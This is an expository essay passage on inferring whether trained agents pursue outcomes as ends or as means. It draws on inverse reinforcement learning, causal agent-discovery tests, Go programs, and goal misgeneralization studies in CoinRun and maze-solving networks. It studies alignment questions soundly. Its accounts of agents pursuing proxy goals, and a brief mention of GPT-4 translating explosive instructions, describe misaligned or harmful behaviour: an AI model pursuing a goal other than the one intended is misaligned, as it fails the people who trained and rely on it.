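These results assume that we know how the agent turns its reward into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent as a reward R and a planner p, where p is any procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to infer both R and p.

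Any reward is then compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour. A chess program that wins nearly every game might get +1 for winning and plan well. It might instead get +1 for losing and plan so badly that it always picks the worst move for losing. Or it might have no reward and a planner that plays these moves whatever the reward is.

The odd explanations are fairly simple by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, so complexity gives little reason to dismiss them. The measure is the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only two minus signs. The pair with no reward needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation must include. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't necessarily help, since a strange enough planner can account for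 the agent's behaviour in all of them.

Their argument doesn't depend on what the environment contains, so it applies equally to games with an opponent. It is less of a problem for AlphaZero than for the humans the paper discusses, because we can read a large part of AlphaZero's planner. Its search code favours moves with higher average scores, which rules out a program that scores losses highly and then picks the lowest-scoring moves. For a network without search, we have no such code to read. When Leela's network rejects a winning sacrifice for a safe move, it could be trying to win and choosing badly, or it could simply be aiming for safety, and we can't tell which from its moves alone. Sandmann and colleagues had to look at its value estimates, which usually favoured the sacrifice.

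### Watching the agent in several environments

If the agent plans well, changing its environment can remove much of the uncertainty about its objective. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides this uncertainty into two parts. "Representational" uncertainty comes from the choice of units. For example, four states with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour as four with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. "Experimental" uncertainty remains because the agent never faces a choice that would distinguish between the possible objectives.

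Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x, and sometimes passes through another square, y. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps y also carries a smaller reward and the agent goes through it whenever this adds no steps. We can't tell which from this maze alone, much as we can't tell from ordinary chess games whether a rook captured on the way to mate was worth something in itself. When the walls are moved, the agent goes to y if y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, which shows that y is rewarding and roughly how much.

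An experimenter who could freely choose where each action leads would need few experiments to estimate an agent's objective. Amin and Singh's procedure first has the agent choose between pairs of states to find the ones it values most and least. It then has the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble on those two, adjusting the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

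They also tested the more realistic case of an experimenter who can only build walls, on a 10 × 10 grid with one square worth 10 points and five worth 1. They tried many pairings of a single maze with a standard inference method. Even the best pairing misjudged some square by more than 5 points on average.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if they differ sufficiently in where actions lead or in how much the agent discounts the future. They also show that a single environment is enough in some tasks of fixed length, but only if we already know the reward for the final state. In chess, that reward is what we are trying to find. An agent rewarded for the result and an agent rewarded for the result plus a bonus for its final lead differ only in their reward for the final state.

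A reward known only "up to a constant" is also more ambiguous in chess than in a task that never ends. In an endless task, the agent collects the constant whatever it does, so the constant doesn't affect its choices. Chess games vary in length, so a constant of 0.001 per move would add 0.1 to a game that lasted 100 moves longer, which equals Plan A's whole advantage over Plan B.

In a two-player game, a new opponent can serve as a new environment, since it changes the odds of each reply without changing the rules, but this helps only if the agent adapts its play to the opponent. AlphaZero doesn't adapt, because its search uses the same network to propose moves for both sides. In a given position, it treats a beginner and a champion alike. New opponents would lead it into new positions, which is useful, but they wouldn't show how it chooses in the same position when the likely replies are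 different.

### Separating reward from progress

A reward that includes shaping can explain an agent's behaviour perfectly in one environment and fail in another. Suppose the reward we infer from a program's games is a list that assigns 0.5 to particular moves that capture a rook. If the rules change so that a captured rook immediately returns to the board, the list still assigns 0.5 to each capture, even though the capture no longer changes the material. An agent trained on this list could keep taking the same rook forever.

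Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this by splitting the inferred reward into two learned parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g can depend only on the current state, and h absorbs whatever looks like shaping. A proof shows that if the environment has no randomness and the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers that reward and h recovers the value function, each up to a constant. In artificial tasks with 16 states, the method recovered the true reward. In larger control tasks where the environment was changed after learning, the learned rewards still led to good behaviour, while methods that did not account for shaping failed.

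Their proof also needs a condition on which states the agent can reach from which. Cao and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues hadn't stated this condition precisely and that on some readings it was too weak. In Cao and colleagues' version, for environments without randomness, two states are linked if the agent can reach either in one step from some shared state, and chains of these links must connect all the states.

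The method carries over to chess only roughly. Even if Black's strategy is fixed, its replies may vary, which makes White's environment random and f only a noisy estimate of how good a move is. Restricting the reward to states suits chess because the result depends on the final position. The restriction would remove a capture bonus that cancels out, and it would turn a bonus the agent keeps into a reward for final positions with more material. But it can't distinguish a reward for winning from a reward for winning with extra material, because both depend only on the final position. Distinguishing them requires evidence about how the agent ranks finished games with the same result but different material.

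## Which interventions would separate an end from a means?

In ordinary chess, a program that aims only to win and one that also aims for extra material both try to get ahead on material. An experimenter can separate them by changing the game so that material no longer affects who wins. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turn this idea into a general test in *Discovering Agents*. They define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. A profit-maximising firm is an agent, since it would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

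### A mouse on ice

In the main example, a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right, and 0.3 if it chooses left.

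The three variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value. The ice links the choice to the position, the cheese's usual place links the position to getting the cheese, and the mouse's decision rule determines the choice. The test is to change one mechanism at a time, make sure the mouse can learn about the change, and check whether its decision rule changes too.

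| Experiment | Chance of moving as chosen | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original set-up | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Right |
| Cheese usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| Ice usually reverses the choice | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.7 | Left |
| Cheese half the time wherever the mouse is | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
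| The same, and ice usually reverses the choice | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |

The mouse responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese, so those responses alone don't show which it cares about, but the last two rows do. Once the mouse's position has no effect on whether it eats, it has no reason to respond to the ice, so its position was only a means. A mouse that liked the right-hand square for its own sake would still switch from right to left when the ice began to reverse its choices.

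Kenton and colleagues call the link from a variable's mechanism to the agent's decision rule "terminal" if it meets two conditions:

1. The decision rule still responds to changes in the variable's mechanism after the experimenter has cut off the variable's effects on everything else.
2. The decision rule stops responding once the experimenter has cut off all the effects of the decision itself.

A variable with such a link is an end for the agent. The cheese meets the first condition because nothing in the example depends on it. The second condition excludes responses that don't aim at anything. If the mouse turned its head by reflex at the smell of cheese, it would do so even when its choice had no influence on where it went.

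### The test in chess

For chess, the variables could be the program's play, its final material lead and the result. The test would then go as follows:

1. Make the result independent of material. The program plays each game to its usual end, but a coin toss decides who gets +1 and who gets −1.
2. Let the program adapt, by continuing its training, until its play settles down.
3. Make two copies of the program and change how one of them can win material. In its games, a capture removes the capturing piece and leaves the other piece on the board.
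4. Let both copies adapt, then compare how they play.

The experimenter also needs a control in which the usual rules decide the result. If the program doesn't respond to the new capture rule even in the control, it may be unable to adapt, and we can't conclude anything from the test.

| Does play respond when the usual rules decide the result? | Does it respond when a coin decides? | What this suggests about material |
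| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | It is a means to winning |
| Yes | Yes | It is an end, or leads to another end that the experimenter hasn't cut off |
| No | No | Nothing, unless we know that the program can adapt |

Nothing in chess comes after the result, so there is no later effect to cut it off from. To test whether the result is an end, we can give the win to the side that gets checkmated and see whether the program's play changes. A program can have several ends. One rewarded for the result plus a bonus for material would respond to both tests, while one rewarded only for its final material would respond only to the change in captures.

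This test can distinguish agents that are hard to tell apart by their ordinary games and value estimates. Suppose again that Plan B leaves the agent five pawns further ahead than Plan A. If a coin toss decides the result, both plans have an expected result of zero. An agent rewarded only for the result has no reason to prefer either plan, and neither does an agent whose bonus cancels out by the end of the game. An agent that keeps a bonus of 0.1 per pawn gets 0.5 more from Plan B, whether it collects the bonus at each capture or at the end. Even a bonus of 0.01 per pawn, which is too small to affect the choice between these plans in ordinary chess, gives the agent a reason to choose Plan B.

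Tomašev and colleagues' experiments with chess variants changed how pieces could be won and used, but material still affected the result. Because the experiments did not break that link, they cannot show whether a network values material as an end or only as a means to winning.

### What the experimenter has to get right

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, their procedure correctly identifies all the decisions and ends. Some of these assumptions are difficult to satisfy in chess.

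The list of variables has to include the agent's real end, or the variables that lead directly to that end will look like ends themselves. In one of the paper's examples, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer that will give correct readings. If the list includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the correctness of the readings, correctness comes out as the end, but if it leaves out correctness, the thermometer appears to be the end. Similarly, someone who recorded a chess program's moves and material but not its results would conclude that it played for material.

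The experimenter must also cut the links between material and everything else it affects. Suppose a program's end is mobility. More pieces usually give it more moves, so it would respond to the new capture rule even when a coin decided the result, and material would look like an end. Cutting the link between material and mobility would prevent this, but chess doesn't allow the two to be fully separated, because a side with only its king can never have more than eight legal moves. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that are logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. Many evaluation concepts in chess don't meet this standard.

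The proof also assumes that the agent always responds optimally and breaks ties consistently. Ties matter because, when a coin flip decides the result, every move is equally good for a program that aims only at winning. In AlphaZero's search, if all moves have the same average value, the number of visits to each move is roughly proportional to the probability p that the network already gave it. Training fits p to those visits, so p changes little. The program could therefore keep capturing pieces long after captures stopped affecting the result.

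Habit alone doesn't invalidate the test, because the test compares play under the two capture rules. But habit is a good reason to introduce the coin toss before the capture rule changes. If both changes came at once, the old value estimates would favour material for a while, and the search would use whichever capture rule applied to gain it. The two copies would then learn different habits, which might persist after those estimates had changed. Random differences between training runs could also look like a response to the capture rule, so the experimenter would need several runs under each rule.

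The answer can also depend on where the experimenter draws the boundaries of the agent. Kenton and colleagues apply their test to an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses actions, and the critic predicts the reward for each one. If the critic is held fixed, changing how actions lead to reward doesn't change what the actor does. The actor's end is a high score from the critic, and the critic's end is an accurate prediction. Neither part has reward as its end, but the whole system does if we treat it as a single agent.

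*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a formal argument for treating the two parts as one agent. It shows that the one-agent description can be a valid abstraction of the more detailed one, meaning that it preserves the relevant causal relationships. AlphaZero's search and value network divide the work in a similar way, although the search also scores finished games exactly. An experimenter could therefore find a different end by testing the search alone, with the value network fixed, than by testing the whole program.

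Jørgensen and colleagues also point out that anything can be described as an agent that values all outcomes equally, since any behaviour is consistent with such indifference. The description is therefore never wrong, but it is useless for predicting what the agent will do. They therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if its behaviour changes in at least some circumstances. The control in the chess test checks for such a change.

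Some critics doubt that the method can find agents in the real world. In the comments on *Discovering agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong that summarises the paper, Roman Leventov argues that if we can't intervene on a mechanism and can observe it only through the variable it controls, the mechanism is a product of the modeller's imagination. This is less of a problem for chess programs, whose rules and scoring are code that an experimenter can edit. One of the paper's authors says in the same discussion that the method's main value is conceptual. Knowing what experiment would settle a question makes the question clearer, even if nobody can run the experiment.

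### Frozen networks

If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold. The thermostat's designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, they count the training process as an agent because it would produce different behaviour in a different environment. They generally don't count the finished policy, because its weights no longer change.

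The chess test lets the program adapt through training, so the result depends on both the network and its training. This limits what the test can show about the learned objective. Suppose training had accidentally led AlphaZero's network to pursue captures for their own sake. Further training during the test would change the network's weights and might remove that goal. If the new capture rule then had no effect on play, we would know that training doesn't reward material, but not what the original network had been pursuing.

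The test also requires access to the training process, and someone with AlphaZero's training code could just read the reward. The test would be more useful for a system whose reward we can apply but not read, such as one whose reward comes from human judges.

A system can sometimes adapt without retraining. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues point out that adaptation happens on different timescales. A species may evolve thicker fur in a cold climate, while a person who feels cold puts on a coat. They suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts to each kind of change.

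By this standard, AlphaZero with its search is more of an agent than its network alone. The search follows the rules in the game code, so if those rules change, it can account for the new ones on the next move. The network's value estimates, though, would still reflect the old rules.

In the LessWrong discussion, one of the paper's authors suggests calling systems that can adapt by themselves "proper agents". A spinal reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so its apparent purpose comes from evolution, much as a thermostat's comes from its designers. Humans are proper agents because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. The author calls these ideas only half developed.

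### Intended outcomes

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome after some other action would make that action just as good. Alice waters her plants intending them to grow, because she would have no reason to water them if they were sure to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still have a reason to start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

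The formal version compares the agent's policy π, its way of choosing actions, with an alternative π̂. The agent intends the outcomes Y if

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it]

and no smaller set of outcomes would be enough. U is the agent's utility, the quantity it tries to maximise. The left side is what the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if it got the outcomes Y anyway. Because the set must be as small as possible, it excludes side effects like the destruction of Alice's car. The full definition also lets the agent intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others, so that it gets no credit for lucky accidents.

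In the three-move ending, taking the rook gives White an expected result of 0.72, and any other move gives a draw. If the rook disappeared whatever White played, and the game continued from the same position as after the capture, a quiet move would also be worth 0.72. White therefore intends to win the rook, even if it is rewarded only for the result. It also intends to win the game, because a quiet move with the same chance of winning would be just as good. It doesn't intend its piece to land on a square of a particular colour.

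Ward and colleagues deliberately define intention to cover means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to operate the machine, since it could skip either step if someone else had already done it. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility. They also show that the same condition applies to an earlier formal definition of instrumental goals. Material lies on such a path both in a program that plays to win and in one that plays for material, so this condition does not distinguish the two programs.

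| | Side effect | Means | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does a guarantee of the outcome remove the reason to act? (Ward and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes, if it is the only end at stake |
| Does the agent still adapt after we cut the outcome's effects? (Kenton and colleagues) | No | No | Yes |

Guarantees can still help separate ends from means if we guarantee the suspected end and check whether the agent keeps pursuing the means. Suppose White's chance of winning is 0.72 whether or not it takes the rook. A program rewarded only for results no longer has a reason to take it. If a program is also rewarded with a bonus of 0.5 for taking the rook, its expected reward is 1.22 for the capture and 0.72 for a quiet move, so it still takes the rook. The coin toss in the chess test works similarly, because it fixes the chance of winning at 50% whatever the program does.

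An agent's intentions depend on its beliefs, which are hard to examine in a real system, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition. Under this version, an agent intends an outcome if its policy changes when the experimenter fixes that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and changes its policy only when it has something to gain. As in Kenton and colleagues' test, a frozen network may fail to respond because it can't take the new situation into account.

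An intervention can also change more than the experimenter meant it to. When Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, it did, but it refused when they added that the user already knew how to make C-4. Read literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may instead have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or give more weight to avoiding harm. In chess, a new capture rule would lead a network into unfamiliar positions, where its play might change for reasons unrelated to its ends.

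### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists have long used interventions of this kind to find out why animals act as they do. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) describes a typical procedure, called outcome devaluation. Hungry rats learn to press a lever and then collect a food pellet from a tray. The experimenters then make the pellets less desirable, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the pellets with illness. They then put the rats back with the lever but deliver no food, so the rats can't learn anything new about what pressing leads to.

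After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food they no longer want. After long training on a single lever with a single food, they keep pressing. Daw and colleagues explain the difference by two ways of choosing actions. Tree search works out where an action leads and how good that outcome is now. Caching stores a single number for how well an action has turned out in the past. If pressing used to lead to a pellet worth 1, its stored value is 1, with no record of what made it valuable. When the pellet's worth falls to 0, tree search immediately gives pressing a value of 0, but the stored value stays at 1. Continued pressing therefore doesn't show that the lever has become an end for the rats.

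Stored values can catch up if the rat gets the unwanted food again, but they do so in reverse order. Suppose that each time, the value of an action moves halfway towards the current value of what follows it:

| Unwanted pellets received | Stored value of pressing | Stored value of reaching into the tray |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

After the rat gets its first unwanted pellet, the stored value of pressing the lever hasn't changed, even though pressing was only ever a way to get food. Kenton and colleagues would let the rat finish learning the new value before measuring its behaviour, and would then find that pressing was a means. The devaluation test deliberately prevents this learning. If the rat stops pressing anyway, we have good evidence that it was pressing for the food. If it continues, pressing might be an end, but the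 rat might also be relying on the stored value.

Studies of brain damage in rats support the second explanation. Daw and colleagues report that damage to the dorsolateral striatum, which they associate with caching, leaves rats sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex, which they associate with tree search, makes rats insensitive even after moderate training. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* reports that people who relied more on a model of the task during training were more sensitive to devaluation later.

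A general loss of appetite could also make an animal press less. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* controls for this by comparing the same mice just after they drink the flavour they earned by pressing and after they drink a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the earned flavour.

*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes another test, contingency degradation, which is closer to the cut that Kenton and colleagues use. The food keeps its value, but the animal now gets it equally often whether or not it presses the lever. An animal that presses to get the food should then press less, while one that acts from habit may continue.

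AlphaZero chooses moves in both ways, since it searches a tree but uses stored values for the positions where the search stops. Suppose we devalued winning by scoring every finished game as 0, without retraining the network. As with the edited code that scored checkmate as −1, the change would have almost no effect in the opening, so the program would still try to capture a rook. The change would matter more near the end of the game. If the network values the position after a rook capture at 0.72, and half the simulations through that move reach a finished game, the capture's average falls to 0.36.

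Daw and colleagues describe a similar pattern in rats, though they call the evidence less persuasive. Even after long training, rats reach into the food tray less once the food is devalued, but they keep pressing the lever, which is further from the reward. A frozen AlphaZero that kept capturing rooks early in the game would therefore fail the devaluation test even if material had only ever been a means to winning.

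## How have such tests fared on trained agents?

We can check how reliable tests for ends are by trying them on agents whose training objective we already know. Go is a convenient place to start because developers can train a program on either of two objectives without changing the rules.

### Points and wins in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones. At the end, each player scores a point for every place on the board they occupy or surround. The second player also gets a fixed compensation, typically 7.5 points, and whoever has more points wins. Territory in Go is much like material in chess, except that it also decides the result.

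Researchers trained a version of Leela Zero, an open-source Go program modeled on AlphaZero, to predict the final difference in points on a 9×9 board, and compared it with networks trained the same way on wins and losses. The score-trained program stopped improving at a level about 1,500 Elo points lower, which implies that it would win less than one game in 5,000 against them. A strong amateur who studied its games found that it couldn't give up points to improve its chances of winning.

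With perfect play, this difference would disappear. A player who always gets the best possible score also wins every game that can be won. The two objectives come apart because real programs are uncertain about how a game will end. Suppose that a program's final lead under each plan follows a bell curve with a known average and spread (these numbers are made up):

| Situation | Plan | Average final lead | Standard deviation | Chance of winning |
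| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ahead | Secure | +5 | 3 | 95% |
| Ahead | Expand | +12 | 10 | 88% |
| Behind | Settle | −5 | 3 | 5% |
| Behind | Invade | −12 | 10 | 12% |

A program that maximises its score expands when it is ahead and settles when it is behind. One that maximises its chance of winning settles when it is ahead, giving up seven points for safety. When it is behind, it expands, accepting a larger average loss for a better chance of winning.

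Programs trained to win also lose points for no benefit. Michael Redmond, a professional player who has commented on AlphaGo's games against itself, often saw the winning side let a lead of 1.5 or 2.5 points shrink to half a point in the last 20 moves without making the win any safer. When nearly all sensible moves win, their value estimates are almost equal, which gives the search little basis for choosing the one that keeps the extra point.

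In *SAI*, Morandin and colleagues (2019) examined whether winning programs play moves that lose points. SAI is a 9×9 Go program whose network, like Leela Zero's, learned from wins and losses, but whose search can aim for a high score. Two strong amateurs scored 40 finished games, 20 won by a very strong Leela Zero network and 20 by SAI, and looked for such moves by the winner. They found none in 11 of Leela Zero's games and 18 of SAI's. Leela Zero won by 6.3 points on average and SAI by 16.0, but Leela Zero was the more successful program and had won all 200 of its games against the weakest network in the experiments.

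The careless moves are better evidence of how a program values territory than the cautious ones. A program that put a small value on points for their own sake might still give up seven of them for a safer win. But it would have no reason to give one up in a game it had already won, provided its search could detect the lost point. So territory looks like a means to winning for Leela Zero. SAI's larger margins also show that a network trained only on results can be used in a search that aims for points.

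### KataGo's mixed objective

KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, has both objectives written into its search. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the quantity that the search maximises for a final lead of x points:

u(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second rewards points, where b is the board's width and c is the weight on the score. Wu set c to 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 after that. At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the lead its network currently predicts, so the second term rewards doing better than expected. Wu added this term to make the program more useful for analysing human games and playing with a handicap.

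On a full 19×19 board with c at 0.4, one point more than expected adds 0.013 to the score term, and ten points add 0.12. The score term stays below 0.4 however large the lead. Raising the chance of winning by one percentage point adds 0.02 to the first term, so ten certain points are worth about six percentage points of winning chance.

If KataGo had to choose between Secure and Expand on a full board, and expected a lead of five points, the seven extra points from Expand would add at most 0.09 to its utility, while the lower chance of winning would subtract 0.13. KataGo would therefore choose Secure, as would a program that maximized only its chance of winning. In a game that it was sure to win, KataGo would take every point it could. Someone who saw only the first kind of decision would miss the part of its objective that rewards points. Someone who tried to infer a fixed reward for each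 final position would also go wrong, because x₀ changes from move to move.

KataGo's network certainly represents territory, because Wu trained it to predict the final score and which side will own each point on the board, as well as the result. Wu explains that this helps because the ownership of each point shows where a lost game went wrong, which the result alone does not. Removing these extra targets from a two-day training run lowered the program's rating from 1329 to 1139, and Wu estimates that reaching the same level without them takes about 1.65 times as long.

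If we set c to zero before a game without changing the network, its territory predictions for any given position would stay the same, but points would affect the search only through the result. No probe of the network could detect this change. To find out whether KataGo values points for their own sake, we have to look at the search or at the moves it makes when the result is no longer in doubt.

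### The moved coin

In Go, the programs' play matched the objectives their developers gave them. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out to produce agents whose behavior didn't match theirs. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

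After 200 million time steps of training on 100,000 levels, the agent reliably reached the coin. The researchers then froze the network's weights and moved the coin to random places, so the result reflects what the agent had already learned. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Moving right had been a means of reaching the coin, and the agent kept doing it when it no longer served that purpose.

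The share of coins collected understates this failure, because the coin is often on the route and an agent that ignores it will still collect many. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up that trained an agent in the same way, reports that it got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that picked at random among three ways of moving right got the coin in 55.50%. The follow-up suggests that the 3.63-point difference may come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

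Langosco and colleagues used a stricter comparison, a policy that treats the coin as invisible. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that policy would, even when every coin it had seen in training was at the end of the level. The coin may therefore have influenced the agent slightly, but "the agent goes right" still describes its behaviour far better than "the agent goes for the coin".

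A little variety in training made a large difference in one game, but it is hard to know in advance how much will be enough. When the researchers placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent missed it much less often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But in a maze game where the reward was cheese near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese was spread over quite a large region.

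An agent that fails in a new setting may also have no goal there at all. To tell a wrong goal from a breakdown, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum runs over possible goals R and includes, for each one, the probability that an agent pursuing it would take this path. The second runs over simple fixed rules d, which react to the surroundings without aiming at anything. The weights η represent how plausible each goal or rule is before we see the path. The researchers tested the method on a 20×20 grid, using paths they made by hand. It gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that led efficiently to the wrong square, and 0.07 to paths that mostly wandered at random. However, the method needs a list of candidate goals, and the researchers acknowledge that it quickly becomes impossible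 to compute in larger environments.

Another of their games is closer to the case of material in chess. The agent earns a reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but in the test the ratio was reversed. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display.

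Langosco and colleagues describe the learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The detour fits that description, but it would also fit a learned routine of collecting the keys first and then going to the chests. The agent's attempts to collect the inventory are harder to explain as part of a sensible plan for opening chests.

### What drives the value estimate in CoinRun?

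Could someone have found the mistake in CoinRun by looking inside the network? *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had already examined an agent trained on the ordinary game. Like the agent in the later experiment, it was an actor-critic system. The study used attribution, which divides a network's output among the features that contributed to it, to see which objects raised or lowered the value estimate.

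Coins usually raised the network's estimated chance of success, and enemies and buzzsaws lowered it. In one frame, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, for a coin. The researchers tested part of this interpretation by editing the network's weights. When they removed the feature that detects buzzsaws, the share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. They did not run this test for coins.

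In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) ran the same published network on levels with the coin moved. The agent ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it, though one could reasonably have concluded from the earlier results that it was trying to get the coin.

Hilton and colleagues had noticed the source of the problem. A coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every level, so training can't determine how the network should divide the credit between them. They give the example of a value estimate that should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The first two rows below are their examples, and the third is another possibility:

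| Credit for the coin | Credit for the wall | Both in view | Coin alone | Wall alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| +3 | −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

All three networks make the same predictions in training. Attribution can in principle show how a particular network divides credit among the objects, but only if the credit for each object stays the same when the objects are apart. When jbkjr and Langosco applied the attribution tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer raised the value estimate. One feature clearly detected coins in ordinary levels, but in the new levels coins appeared in several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground.

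Hilton advised some caution about this comparison in a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's post. The network had trained on an older version of the game with slightly different graphics, and the researchers had used the altered levels both to choose the features and to measure their effect. The coin's contribution might have weakened without disappearing. But Hilton agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

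Langosco and colleagues ran a cleaner test on their own agent. They collected 950 images from different stages of levels, some showing a coin and some not, and averaged the critic's value estimates. The values were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. This critic therefore resembles the case in the third row of the table.

The agent was trained to get the coin, but its critic had learned to value the wall at the end of the level, and its actor had learned to go right. Even an accurate reading of the critic would therefore have given the wrong answer about the actor. The researchers tested the agent with the wall made permeable. The critic gave its highest values when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin used to be. An actor seeking the same thing would have stopped there or come back, but this one kept moving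 right and passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

The actor and critic can diverge like this because the critic only guides the actor's training and doesn't choose moves during play. AlphaZero's search uses its value estimates directly, so those estimates are a better guide to the moves it chooses. Leela's network without search is closer to the CoinRun agent in this respect.

So examining the agent's internals alone would probably not have revealed the mistake, at least not on ordinary levels. Hilton and colleagues did warn that coins and walls were confounded, and a careful reader could have worked out from this what to test. The decisive step was to separate the coins from the walls and watch what the agent did.

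### Redirecting a maze-solver

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) both read and changed the internals of one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right 5×5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

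Mini and colleagues studied 5,239 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple regression on three distances predicted the network's choice with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which helped predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps along the path. The network was more likely to go to cheese that was close on the screen, even if a wall made the route long. The researchers conclude that the network has several goals and that the layout of the maze helps determine which one it follows.

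Researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked where the cheese was. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers replaced the activations in these channels with activations from other mazes. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

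Then they set a single activation, one of 32,768 at that layer, to a high value. The network often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It was much harder to steer to some places than others, especially those far from the route to the top right corner. On 13×13 mazes, the average probability per step of following the path to the chosen square was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all 11 channels edited. Moving the actual cheese worked better, which suggests that the network has other ways of tracking it.

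Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. The experiment shows that the network uses them to decide where to go, which is much more than a probe could show, but it doesn't show that the network pursues the cheese as an end in itself. Suppose a chess network had a similar map of undefended enemy pieces. If we marked an empty square on that map, the network might send a rook there, even if it captured pieces only in order to win. Marking the square would change where the network registers a target, but it wouldn't tell us why the network pursues targets.

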